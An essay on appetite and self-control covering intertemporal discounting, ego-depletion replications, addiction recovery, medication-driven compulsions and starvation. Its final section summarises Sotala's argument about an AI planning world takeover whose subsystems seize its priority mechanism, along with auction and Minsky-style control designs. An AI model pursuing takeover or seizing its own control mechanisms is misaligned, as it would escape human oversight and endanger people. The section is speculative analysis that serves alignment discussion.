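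Glimcher and colleagues' second experiment created a problem for nearly everyone. They added sixty days to both options, so that the earliest money was two months away. On Ainslie's formula, people should have become more patient. Instead, they discounted the later sum just as steeply, as though the clock started at the earliest date on offer. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, describe value as falling hyperbolically from the soonest reward available:

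V = A / (1 + k(D − S)),

where S is the delay until that soonest reward. With the earlier example of 50 against 100 a day and a half later, and k at 1 per day, the two are worth 50 and 40 whether the 50 comes now or in ten days. The person would take the smaller reward both times and never reverse her preference. If that held for pastries too, a dieter would have no more resolve the night before than at the bakery door. It may not hold, because a payment onto a debit card has no smell, and people do take side streets and join Christmas clubs.

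### One value with changing weights

A dieter usually has to weigh a food's taste against its effect on her health. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, scanned dieters' brains while they made real choices about what to eat. The dieters had rated each food separately for taste and health. Some regularly turned down tasty, unhealthy food, while others mostly ate what they liked.

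In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, tracked how much the person wanted to eat each food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and its activity was correlated with that of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Hare and colleagues propose that self-control works by changing how much health counts in a single value signal.

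In its simplest form,

value = taste + w × health,

where w is the weight on health. Give a pastry 2 for taste and −2 for health, and an apple 1 for each. The dieter takes the apple if w is above one third and the pastry if w is below it. At a w of 0.5 the apple leads by 1.5 to 1, and at 0.2 the pastry leads by 1.6 to 1.2. The pastry tastes equally good in both cases. Her appetite gains control without getting any stronger, because its opponent has lost weight. If w falls to zero, no amount of harm to her health will put her off, though a high price still might.

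This resembles a common currency, at least for foods that differ in taste and healthiness. It doesn't show that the dieter has a single motive, because taste and health could come from separate subsystems that contribute to one signal. A correlation between two regions also doesn't show that one changes the other. A later experiment by Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel gives better support because it changed what people attended to. When the experimenters asked people to consider how healthy each food was, they chose healthier food, and the value signal responded more to health.

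### Hunger today and hunger next week

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving and strong emotion as visceral factors. He argued that each makes whatever would relieve it much more attractive and crowds out other aims. As the factor intensifies, attention narrows to the present. A mildly sleepy driver can weigh her tiredness against getting home, but a very sleepy one may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Loewenstein also argued that people who aren't in such a state underestimate how much it will affect them.

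Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested part of this in 1998 with office workers in Amsterdam. They asked each worker to choose a snack for delivery a week later, from a list that included fruit, chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The delivery was also due at one of these two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

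| State when choosing | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People clearly planned for their future hunger, since expecting it raised the share by 30 points or more. But being hungry at four in the afternoon, when they chose, also raised it, by 22 points in the first column and 16 in the second. The snack was for a different afternoon and would do nothing for that hunger. This second effect requires no foresight, because a hungry person finds chocolate more appealing when she fills in the form.

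When the snacks arrived, the workers could choose again, and many who had ordered fruit took something unhealthy instead. Still, about a fifth of those who were hungry when they ordered and expected to be hungry at delivery had ordered fruit, though an afternoon without food causes only mild hunger.

Attempts to isolate the chemistry behind hunger's effect on choice have produced mixed results. Ghrelin is a hormone that the stomach releases before meals. *A randomized controlled experimental medicine study of ghrelin in value-based decision making* reports that a dose of ghrelin changed how activity at the back of the brain related to people's discounting of delayed rewards. But *Human risk taking and metabolic state* describes two studies of a different form of the hormone, desacyl-ghrelin, which found no credible evidence that it altered how people took risks. Hunger involves many signals,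 so one hormone may reproduce only a little of hunger's effect on choice.

### Does self-control run out?

In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that resisting one temptation uses up the strength to resist the next, which they called ego depletion. If that were true, even a weak appetite could determine what a person does by persisting. In their best-known experiment, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, and others had to eat radishes. All then worked on a puzzle that had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, and the biscuit eaters after about 19.

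Many similar experiments followed, and in 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests. On average, people who had just exercised self-control did worse than people who hadn't by 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would do worse than one from the second about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, so the published average could be far too high. Several groups of laboratories then ran the same tests with plans they had fixed in advance.

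| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

In the first two, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. With a d of 0.06, the 67% would fall to about 52%. The third found a small effect that was unlikely to be due to chance, and d rose to 0.16 when Junhua Dang and colleagues left out people who seemed to have answered at random.

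Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the 2016 test had not required much self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw some words containing an "e" but not others. In the original task, people first spent several minutes crossing out every "e", which built a habit they then had to break. The 2016 version left out this first stage. The objection was reasonable, and the 2021 project, which Vohs led, addressed it by using procedures that specialists in the effect had helped to choose. The planned analysis still found almost no effect. An unplanned analysis that included every participant gave a d of 0.08, and the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue.

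Defenders of the theory now say that people conserve their willpower more than they exhaust it, and that a few minutes of effort may be too little to matter. Hours of hard mental work may well impair self-control, but that isn't the claim that made the theory famous, and the radish experiment can't support it. The University of Chicago cites the diary study as further support because people who had resisted more often and more recently were less successful at resisting their next desire. But temptations may also be unusually strong on days when there are many of them, and people are more likely to drink in the evening. The mental resource in Fudenberg and Levine's later model therefore has weak experimental support, at least over the few minutes that most experiments last.

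The diaries also raise doubts about the idea that self-control is a form of strength. Participants who scored high on a self-control questionnaire resisted their desires less often than low scorers and were no more successful when they tried. They had weaker desires and fewer conflicts, apparently because they avoided temptation. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) discusses this puzzle and connects it with deliberate indulgence. It cites a 2014 study in which people with more self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after a demanding task, which is hard to explain if they have larger reserves of strength.

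### From mild temptations to extreme ones

In the diary data, people gave in to 11% of resisted desires at strength 1 and 26% at strength 7. If the same curve continued, people would give in half the time at a strength of about 13, but nobody knows what 13 would mean on a scale that ends at 7, or how far above 7 starvation would be. The curve also comes from a formula that approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so it would predict that people sometimes resist even an overwhelming desire, whether or not anyone actually could.

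Laboratory temptations also don't show whether people could resist a much stronger appetite. A thirsty volunteer in a scanner can leave and find a tap, and an office worker who orders fruit can buy crisps on the way home. Someone who resists every such temptation may still be unable to resist food after a week without eating. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because a volunteer who takes the chocolate loses almost nothing and may have had no reason to try harder.

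Recruitment narrows the range further. Hofmann and colleagues paid their participants €20, with cinema tickets for those who answered more than 80% of the beeps. The participants' average age was 25, and nearly three quarters were university students. Tobacco accounted for 5% of the reported desires and alcohol for 3%. Someone who spends the day trying to find heroin is unlikely to join such a study, and even less likely to answer seven beeps a day.

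## Addiction, illness and starvation: the strongest appetites in people

Someone who spends the day looking for heroin may never answer a beeper, but some heavy drug users will live on a hospital ward for weeks if researchers supply the drug. Hart (2000), in *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans*, offered six experienced cocaine smokers a choice between cocaine and a $5 voucher for either cash or merchandise. In each session, they sampled that day's dose, which ranged from 0 to 50 mg, and then made five choices. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was higher, and less often when the voucher was for cash rather than merchandise.

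WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013) reprints Hart's description of this research. The participants typically spent between $100 and $500 a week on crack. His team excluded anyone who was trying to quit, because it thought giving them cocaine would be unethical. One participant, a 39-year-old bookseller who smoked crack at least four or five times a week, chose five dollars over another hit about fifteen minutes after his last one.

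The dose he refused for five dollars was low, though. When the dose was fairly high, participants typically kept choosing crack over the money, according to Big Think. Some of those who took the cash may also have planned to buy crack with it after discharge.

Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans*, tested whether offering more money would change how often people chose a drug. They recruited 13 men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month. On one day each man sniffed a dose of methamphetamine, d-amphetamine or a placebo, and received either $5 or $20. The next day he had ten chances to press a button to earn either a tenth of that dose or a tenth of that money each time. The men chose the drug 41% of the time when $5 was on offer and 17% of the time when $20 was. Both figures include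 placebo sessions, so they probably understate how often the men chose the real drugs.

The preference for $20 is more impressive given the work it took. Each further portion of a reward took more presses than the last, from 50 for the first to 2,800 for the tenth, but the requirements for drug and money rose separately. A man could therefore earn half of each reward with 3,100 presses. The men offered $20 came close to choosing money eight times and the drug twice, which took 6,500 presses, about twice as many as an even split, and earned less of the drug.

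Only three of the 13 men met the criteria for dependence, the diagnosis closest to addiction. The results therefore show that money can outweigh a drug for regular users but provide little evidence about people with the most severe addictions.

### Paying people not to use drugs

Contingency management offers patients a similar choice outside the laboratory. Clinics give them vouchers, cash or prizes for meeting a goal, usually a drug-free urine test. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* combines trials of this treatment. Incentives significantly increased abstinence in 18 of 22 studies of cocaine and other stimulants. The average effect was 0.70 standard deviations, so about 76% of patients with incentives did better than the average patient without them. For illicit opioids, the figures were 0.58 and about 72%.

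Incentives can have some effect on severe addictions too. In one trial in clinics for US veterans, they lengthened abstinence among people dependent on alcohol but had no significant effect among people dependent on stimulants. *An implementation-focused process evaluation of an incentive intervention effectiveness trial* suggests that the stimulant users had less serious dependence than participants in earlier, successful trials. If incentives worked only against weak cravings, these milder cases should have responded better than the earlier participants did.

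It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* notes that shorter programmes have shown larger effects, which suggests that the effect fades. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which patients who received incentives for 36 weeks gave more cocaine-free samples between weeks 24 and 36 than patients whose incentives had ended after 12 weeks. But *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a recent meta-analysis in which patients who had received incentives were more likely to be abstinent a year after treatment than patients who had received other treatments.

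These trials don't refute Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which a cue makes someone take a drug regardless of the consequences. A patient who will earn a voucher on Friday may avoid her dealer's street on Monday. The voucher would then work without her having to resist a craving. Hart's bookseller is better evidence against the hot mode, because he refused crack with a pipe beside him and a nurse ready to light it.

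*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* proposes that incentives work partly by giving a patient something specific to think about other than the drug. That would explain why prizes can work better than vouchers that cost the clinic more. If incentives worked only because patients valued the money more than the drug, the more valuable reward should work better.

### Soldiers, patients and the general population

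The best-known evidence that addiction can end quickly comes from American soldiers in Vietnam. Lee Robins interviewed men who had returned in 1971. About 45% had used opium or heroin there, according to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, and about a fifth had been addicted. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that only 5% of the addicted men were still addicted in their first year at home. Roughly half of them used heroin again after their return, but only about 12% became addicted again, even briefly, within three years.

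American patients of an earlier generation did much worse. *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder* gives 1943 figures for a federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky. Six months after discharge, 13% of voluntary patients were abstinent, compared with 27% of those a court had sent there as a condition of probation and 31% of those on parole. The threat of prison may explain this difference, though the groups probably also differed in other ways.

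The soldiers had several advantages over the Lexington patients. They left behind the places and people they associated with heroin, and at home the drug was harder to get and cost more. Most had not been addicted before the war. The army tested their urine before they flew home and held back anyone who failed, so they had a strong reason to stop. Their recovery shows that heroin's control can be temporary, but we don't know how long it would have lasted if they had stayed in Vietnam.

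Addicted doctors have an even stronger reason to stop, because they can lose their licences. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, report that 70% to 90% of addicted doctors in monitoring programmes are working and still have their licences after five years. Few other patients have as much to lose or are supervised as closely.

*Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) uses a survey of more than 42,000 people from the general US population, which asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug whether they still were. Roughly the same proportion of the remaining users stopped each year, however long they had been dependent. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the time it took half of the users to stop.

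| Drug | Time for half to stop | Share stopping each year | Long-term users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 16% | About 5% still dependent well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 years | 11% | About 8% still heavy users well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 4% | Over 15% still heavy drinkers well into their 60s |

Most people who become dependent on an illegal drug do so at about 20, and most have stopped by 30. Only 16% of those dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment of any kind, including self-help groups. Clinicians therefore see a minority of cases, mainly the ones that last, and a doctor who met only those patients would reasonably conclude that addiction is permanent.

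### Choice or disease?

Heyman concludes that addiction is a disorder of choice. He accepts that drugs change the brain and that addiction runs in families, but points out that voluntary behaviour also depends on the brain and on genes. He judges whether drug use is voluntary by whether its consequences can change it. People say they quit because of money, legal trouble or shame in front of their children, whereas such worries don't cure Alzheimer's disease. In his view, people keep using a drug because its benefits come at once and its harms later, so each dose can look like the best option even when the whole pattern is the worst. This is close to Ainslie's explanation of temptation.

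He also argues that if long use made quitting harder, the share of users who stop each year would fall over time, which it doesn't. But people who have used a drug for longer are also older, and more likely to have jobs and children that give them reasons to stop. These reasons could offset any increase in the difficulty of quitting.

Pickard (2017), in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction*, also describes people who deliberately go through withdrawal to lower their tolerance, so that their next supply costs less. This is strong evidence that they can plan and endure a painful craving, though they still intend to use. Pickard denies that having a choice makes addicted people blameworthy. She argues that patients in therapy need to think of themselves as able to act differently, but that blaming them doesn't help.

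Heavy use can also have causes other than craving. Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine*, suggests that some people keep using partly because quitting would mean losing their friends and their identity as addicts. She describes an informal study in which the psychologist Robert West asked smokers in their first week of quitting whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were abstinent and none of the others were. The self-described ex-smokers may simply have had weaker cravings. But if Pickard is right, some of the losses people accept to keep using reflect loyalty or fear more than an overwhelming appetite.

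Defenders of the view that addiction is a brain disease answer that the population figures include many people who were never severely addicted. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, cite a study that asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who met the criteria the first time should have met them again, but only about 30% of women and 65% of men from the general population did. Among people from treatment units, about 90% of women and 95% of men did. Some apparent recoveries may therefore reflect doubtful diagnoses.

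Opioid addiction, which Heyman's survey figures leave out, also looks more persistent. Heilig and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of surviving patients are stably abstinent after ten to thirty years, and that people with opioid addiction die at about 15 times the usual rate. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* reports that in an Australian group, the share who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18 to 20 years. This seems more hopeful, but both findings can be true, because a person who hasn't used for a month may still relapse.

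Heilig and colleagues accept that addicted people respond to incentives, but argue that addiction can still be a disease because the ability to choose well can be damaged without being lost. That ability also varies with the state of the body. In a 1940 experiment, chimpanzees normally chose a banana over morphine, but those in withdrawal chose the morphine. On this view, an addicted person chooses well most of the time but is more likely than other people to make a potentially fatal choice.

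A small probability of giving in can have large effects, because abstinence requires resisting every time. Suppose someone meets ten temptations a day and resists each with a probability of 99%. If the chances are independent, her probability of getting through a month without a lapse is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If she resisted 99.9% of the time, it would be about 0.74. She would seem in control to anyone who watched her for an hour, even though her family would see her relapse every month.

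The two sides therefore agree that craving is not dominant. Their remaining dispute is partly about the word "disease" and partly about how large an incentive a person needs. Someone who will refuse a drink only if she is paid $50, when most people in her position would refuse it for nothing, responds to incentives but is also impaired. *Addiction and Choice* shows convincingly that most people stop and that ordinary reasons help them to, but not that stopping is as easy for them as it would be for anyone else. Heilig and colleagues admit that brain scans can't yet reliably distinguish addicted people from others. Pickard, in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, says she doesn't know whether addiction is a brain disease, and guesses that some cases are and others aren't.

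*Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* argues that drug use can be voluntary, chosen and compulsive at once if the decision-making system has parts. One part might regularly cause a certain kind of bad decision, and effort alone might rarely be enough to override it. This account fits a strong but limited influence better than the irresistible desire that philosophers imagine.

### Appetites that a medicine strengthens

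Nobody knows what most addicted people would have been like without the drug. Patients with Parkinson's disease allow a better comparison. Many take dopamine agonists, which make movement easier by acting on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some then start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex in ways that alarm their families. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada.

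| Disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of these | 17.1% | 6.9% |

All four disorders were two and a half to just over three times as common among patients on an agonist. The medicines seem to strengthen the pursuit of rewards in general, and a patient's habits and opportunities may determine whether he gambles or overeats. This fits Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking", since a person can feel driven to gamble even when he no longer enjoys it.

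Doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who may be more prone to gambling anyway, so the table alone doesn't prove that the medicine is responsible. Patients who stop or reduce the medicine provide better evidence. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed 15 patients with at least one of these disorders for an average of more than two years. Twelve had stopped their agonist or greatly reduced it, and ten of those twelve no longer met the criteria. Their character and past had not changed, so the change in medication seems to have removed most of the appetite's power.

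While it lasts, such an appetite can influence a patient's planning as well as his actions, and he can lose his savings or his marriage to it. Many patients hide their gambling for months, which takes some control, such as waiting to gamble until a spouse is out. The medicine raises the odds of losing control but doesn't make it inevitable, since about 83% of patients on an agonist had none of the four disorders.

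A case that Russell Portenoy and colleagues published in 1986 is closer to that of the rats that starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat her chronic pain. She found that it could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current.

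This case is extreme by the usual measures, because for a long time the stimulation displaced almost everything else she did. Yet at times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon afterwards. Some part of her motivation still opposed the stimulation and could briefly determine what she did. Nobody tested what would have made her stop using the device, and doctors presumably publish such a case because it is so unusual.

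### Hunger that meals don't satisfy

In Prader–Willi syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, babies feed poorly but children later develop a hunger that ordinary meals don't satisfy. Some steal food, eat from rubbish bins or eat things that aren't food, and many families lock the kitchen. In a survey of 486 deaths among people with the syndrome in the United States, Merlin Butler and colleagues (2017) attributed about 6% to choking. A few people have died after eating so much that their stomachs ruptured.

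This appetite can last for life. It also affects planning, and people with the syndrome may hide food or work out where someone keeps the key. But they don't eat constantly whenever food is available. Caregivers report that people with the syndrome are often calmer when they know exactly when the next meal will come and that they can't get any food before then. This certainty seems to weaken the drive's effect on attention and mood, though the hunger remains.

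It is hard to know how much of the overeating comes from the strength of the hunger. Most people with the syndrome also have some intellectual disability and find it difficult to change their plans, so they may be less able than others to resist an equally strong appetite. A drug trial isolates the effect of hunger somewhat better. In 2025 US regulators approved diazoxide choline, the first medicine for this symptom. In the main trial, about half of the 77 people already taking it switched to a placebo for 16 weeks. On a 36-point questionnaire for caregivers, their food-related behaviour worsened by about five points more than that of people who stayed on the medicine.

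### Turning an appetite down

Medicines that imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals, make the same kind of test possible in far more people. One of them, tirzepatide, also imitates a second gut hormone. In 2025 Corby Martin and colleagues published a six-week trial of tirzepatide in 114 adults with overweight or obesity. After three weeks, it had reduced what people ate at an unlimited lunch by about 525 calories more than a placebo had. People taking it reported less hunger and fewer cravings, but no significant increase in deliberate restraint.

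These people's restraint seems to have stayed about the same while the appetite it opposed got weaker, though someone who knew only what they ate might have thought their willpower had improved. If a person now leaves food on the plate, the earlier gap between their appetite and their restraint can't have been larger than the drop in appetite that the medicine caused. This would be a useful upper limit if researchers could measure appetite and restraint on one scale. Nausea, a common side effect, complicates the comparison because a person who feels sick has a new reason not to eat.

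Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) tested a related medicine, semaglutide, on drinking. They gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, who weren't seeking treatment, either low doses or a placebo for nine weeks. People on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory session where alcohol was freely available. At home, they craved alcohol less and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank, but they didn't drink on significantly fewer days. The medicine seems to have reduced the urge to have another drink more than the likelihood of starting. An earlier trial of exenatide, another medicine of this type, found no significant reduction in heavy drinking among its 127 patients overall, so the effect of these medicines on drinking is still uncertain.

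The appetite returns when people stop the treatment. In a 2022 extension of a large semaglutide trial, participants had lost an average of about 17% of their weight, and they regained two thirds of that loss in the year after the medicine and coaching ended. Sixteen months of eating less had apparently not taught them enough restraint to resist their former hunger.

### Starving by choice

In the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys put 36 conscientious objectors on about half their usual food for 24 weeks, to learn how to treat famine victims after the war. The men lost about a quarter of their weight and became preoccupied with food. They read cookbooks, licked their plates and lost interest in sex, and some chewed dozens of packs of gum a day.

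Yet most of them kept to the diet, even though they could walk past shops and restaurants in Minneapolis. One man broke down after eating ice cream and stolen sweets, and Keys then required the men to go out in pairs. He left four of the 36 out of his main results, some of them because they had eaten more than the diet allowed. When he later let the others eat freely, they ate far more than before the experiment, and some still felt hungry after enormous meals.

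Hunger therefore controlled these men's attention much more than their actions. A habit can do the reverse, making someone eat a bun while thinking of something else. The men had unusual reasons to hold out. They had already accepted hardship for their beliefs, Keys had picked them from hundreds of volunteers, and they knew the date the hunger would end.

In 1981, 23 Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland went on hunger strike at different times to demand political prisoner status. Ten died, after 46 to 73 days without food. Most of the others survived because relatives authorised medical treatment or because the prisoners ended the strike together. Staff left meals in the cells, so the men could have eaten at any time.

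Bobby Sands, the first to die in the 1981 Irish hunger strike, went 66 days without food and so refused about 200 meals. If each refusal had been a separate gamble, he would have needed about a 99.65% chance of refusing each meal to have an even chance of refusing them all. More plausibly, he decided once and treated every meal as part of that decision, as people do when they follow what Ainslie calls personal rules. His death would then have made it harder for the men still refusing food to make an exception.

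These deaths show that some people can resist hunger until they die, so hunger is not dominant in everyone. They don't show how many people could do the same, because the strikers had volunteered and their leaders chose among them partly for their resolve. Hunger also often fades after the first few days of a complete fast, so these men may have felt less of it than the Minnesota volunteers, who ate a little every day. The strikers also drank water, so the strikes didn't test whether they could resist thirst.

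### Holding one's breath

Nobody has refused to breathe the way hunger strikers refuse to eat, and even very determined people usually give in within a minute or two. One reason is that eating takes a series of deliberate movements, which hunger can motivate but can't directly produce. Breathing has its own controller in the brainstem, which works the muscles during sleep and can override a person's effort to keep them still.

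The urge to breathe depends on more than how badly the body needs air. In 1954 Ward Fowler asked people to hold their breath until they had to give up, then let them take a few breaths of a gas with too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. Their blood gases didn't improve, but they felt relief and could hold their breath again for some time. The movement of breathing alone seems to have eased the urge.

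Training can postpone the limit, and some divers hold their breath for more than eleven minutes without breathing pure oxygen first. Swimmers can also postpone it by accident. Breathing hard before a dive removes carbon dioxide, which produces much of the urge to breathe, without adding much oxygen. A swimmer who does this may faint before the urge is strong enough to send her to the surface, then inhale water when she starts breathing again.

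## Arguments about subagents taking control of an AI system

A diver holding her breath cannot stop her brainstem from eventually making her breathe, however determined she is. An AI system with many parts would also need a mechanism to settle which part acts next, and its designers would have to decide whether the parts could alter that mechanism. Kaj Sotala argued that either decision could go badly in a 2023 post, *Quick thoughts on the implications of multi-agent views of mind on AI takeover*, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Subagents* page.

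He was answering the hopeful argument that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or a machine, has too much internal conflict to pursue one goal. If so, there is less reason to fear an AI that quickly outgrows human control and turns everything into paperclips, the standard example of a powerful machine with a pointless aim.

### Stuck priorities and seized controls

Sotala agrees that complex minds are hard to unify. He imagines an AI that plans to take over the world and gives most of its priority to the subsystem that works on nanotechnology. This subsystem keeps refining theoretical details long after they stop mattering to the plan. If the other subsystems can't affect the mechanism that allots priority, the AI will keep thinking only about nanotechnology, even if they recognise that the work is hopeless. If they can affect it, each has a reason to seize the mechanism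 and keep itself in charge, even after its work stops being useful.

Getting stuck is a form of capture with no natural end. A mouse stops eating partly because food reduces its hunger, but solving problems in nanotechnology need not make nanotechnology less of a priority. This could happen even in a system of simple drives, because no part has to plan it. Only a subagent could seize the mechanism, because doing so would require a subsystem to represent the mechanism, foresee losing its priority and act to prevent that.

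Some designs also fall between Sotala's two cases, because the parts could affect the mechanism but not exploit it. In Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo's model of the brain's energy supply, each system's cap depends on what the other system requests, so no system gains by exaggerating its needs. An auction can have a similar effect. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes one that researchers at the Kempner Institute have built, in which AI agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute.

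In *Economy of Minds*, the agents all use the same language model but have different prompts, and they bid for control. At each step, every agent checks whether it should respond to the situation, and the highest bidder among those that qualify takes control. The design extends Eric Baum's Hayek machine, in which the winner pays what it bid.

In a made-up example, a nanotechnology agent starts with 100 units of money, pays 20 for each turn, and earns 5 from each turn's work. After six turns it has 10 units left and can't afford a seventh. Agents can't change the auction's rules, but their results affect who wins.

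This works only if the payments reflect what matters. If the nanotechnology agent earned 25 units for every design it finished, useful or not, it would never run out of units. Sotala expects AI systems to have this kind of problem, as people do. In his example, people play games or smoke to feel more in control of their surroundings, though neither gives them more control.

### Minsky's marketplace

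Sotala refers to Marvin Minsky's account of subagents that bid against one another in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky also warns in the book that direct control would be fatal. MIT Media Lab's slides about the book, *Society of Mind* (2015), shorten this warning to "Directness is dangerous!"

In *16.3 Mental Proto-Specialists*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky imagines building an artificial animal with a separate small mind for each need. If each mind also had its own body parts, the animal would have a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet. The minds therefore have to share one body, and *16.4 Cross-Exclusion* considers a central marketplace in which the most urgent need takes control.

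Minsky thought such a marketplace could kill the animal. Suppose it is very hungry and almost as thirsty. It walks north to a plain for food, but after one bite its thirst is more urgent, so it sets out for a lake in the south. After one sip, its hunger is more urgent again. The animal spends its life walking between the two while both needs get worse.

Holding the auction less often would prevent this, but the animal would then react too slowly to emergencies. Minsky's other solution is cross-exclusion, in which each active part inhibits its rivals. As a rival weakens, it inhibits the leader less, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Suppose hunger starts at 10 and thirst at 9, and in every round each loses a fifth of the other's current strength. After eight rounds, thirst is at zero and hunger is still at about 3.7, so the animal can finish its meal.

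Sotala's obsessed subsystem could stay in charge by suppressing its rivals. Minsky notes that once one part of a mind has suppressed the others, weak signals from outside have scarcely any effect, and it takes a strong one to change the winner. A mind needs some of this suppression to avoid wasting its time switching, but with too much it may be unable to stop what it is doing. The mice that kept choosing food for about 16 turns and then switched to water seem to have avoided both problems, with the help of some randomness.

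Minsky had another safeguard, the principle of noncompromise. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* quotes his statement that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. *3.1 Conflict* gives the example of a child at play. Builder's goal is to add blocks to a tower, and Wrecker's is to knock it down. A long dispute between them weakens Play, the agent above them, and Eat or Sleep may take over. But this safeguard removes agents with internal conflicts, and the nanotechnology subsystem has none, so it would keep its place.

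Bidding also requires a currency. In *28.2 Magnitude and Marketplace*, Minsky suggests that parts of the brain might use a chemical in limited supply, or a quantity that exists only as a calculation. He suspects that the pleasure of success is such a currency. A part that could produce the currency for itself could outbid every rival. A limited chemical makes that harder, but a calculated quantity is secure only if no part can tamper with the calculation.

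### How unified could an AI become?

Sotala concludes that the first superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, will probably be in conflict with itself and fail at anything as complex as taking over the world. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because he thinks AI systems can become far more unified than people, and different developers will keep building them until one succeeds. If each system independently had a one in twenty chance of being unified enough, the chance that at least one of twenty systems would be is about 64%. The attempts may not be independent, however, because people might respond to early failures by stopping or changing the design.

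He has some reasons to expect an AI to be more unified than a person. People vary in how unified they are. In his view, trauma divides a person further, while therapy and some forms of meditation bring the parts together, and a designer could copy their effects in an AI. Some inner conflict in humans also has social causes. A child whose family punishes anger may learn to suppress it but still want to express it whenever that is safe. An AI trained for a single goal would have no such reason to be inconsistent, although a chatbot that has to please everyone might.

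One objection from readers of Sotala's post was that enough training might merge the subagents, perhaps leaving the one with the most stable goals in charge. Sotala thought that training could remove outright contradictions between the subagents, but not the subagents themselves. He expects specialized subagents to remain more efficient at different tasks, such as planning nanotechnology and understanding other people. There are also physical limits on how much information a mind can bring together in one place. The objection combines two outcomes, though, because one subagent would dominate if its goals displaced the others, but not if the subagents merged by compromise.

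Another reader suggested that an AI might have one planner commanding parts that have no goals. Someone who uses AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't acquire a second self that cares about proteins. The planner could likewise divide its work into pieces so small that no part needs to plan. The reader admitted this might be less efficient than giving the parts more independence, but thought it might keep the goal more stable.

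Minsky's example in *16.7 Exploitation* shows how little such parts would need to understand. Thirst has no information about what a cup looks like or how to pick one up. It makes See call up the image of a cup and switches on Find, which later switches on Get. None of these helpers has to want a drink. But if See is occupied with some other object, Get will fetch the wrong thing. A part without goals, and so with no reason to seize control, can therefore change what the whole does.

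The remaining objection was that danger depends on competence. An AI could harm people by pursuing a harmful goal imperfectly, as long as it did so better than people could oppose it, and it may do damage before its internal conflicts interfere. Sotala largely accepted this. He took the original argument to be about a sudden takeover by one supremely capable machine, and he agreed that less unified systems could still become more competent than people and sometimes get lucky. The Parkinson's patients who lost their savings to gambling were not single-minded either, since many of them could wait to gamble until a spouse had gone out.

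### Reflexes that outweigh a planner

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander gives another reason to expect divided AI systems. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that improve performance. Alexander suggests that this would first produce something like reflexes, which are shortcuts that work well enough on the training task. A planning module that pursues goals might develop later, on top of the reflexes. It would initially be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely on them. With more training, the system should rely more on planning, but perhaps not in every situation.

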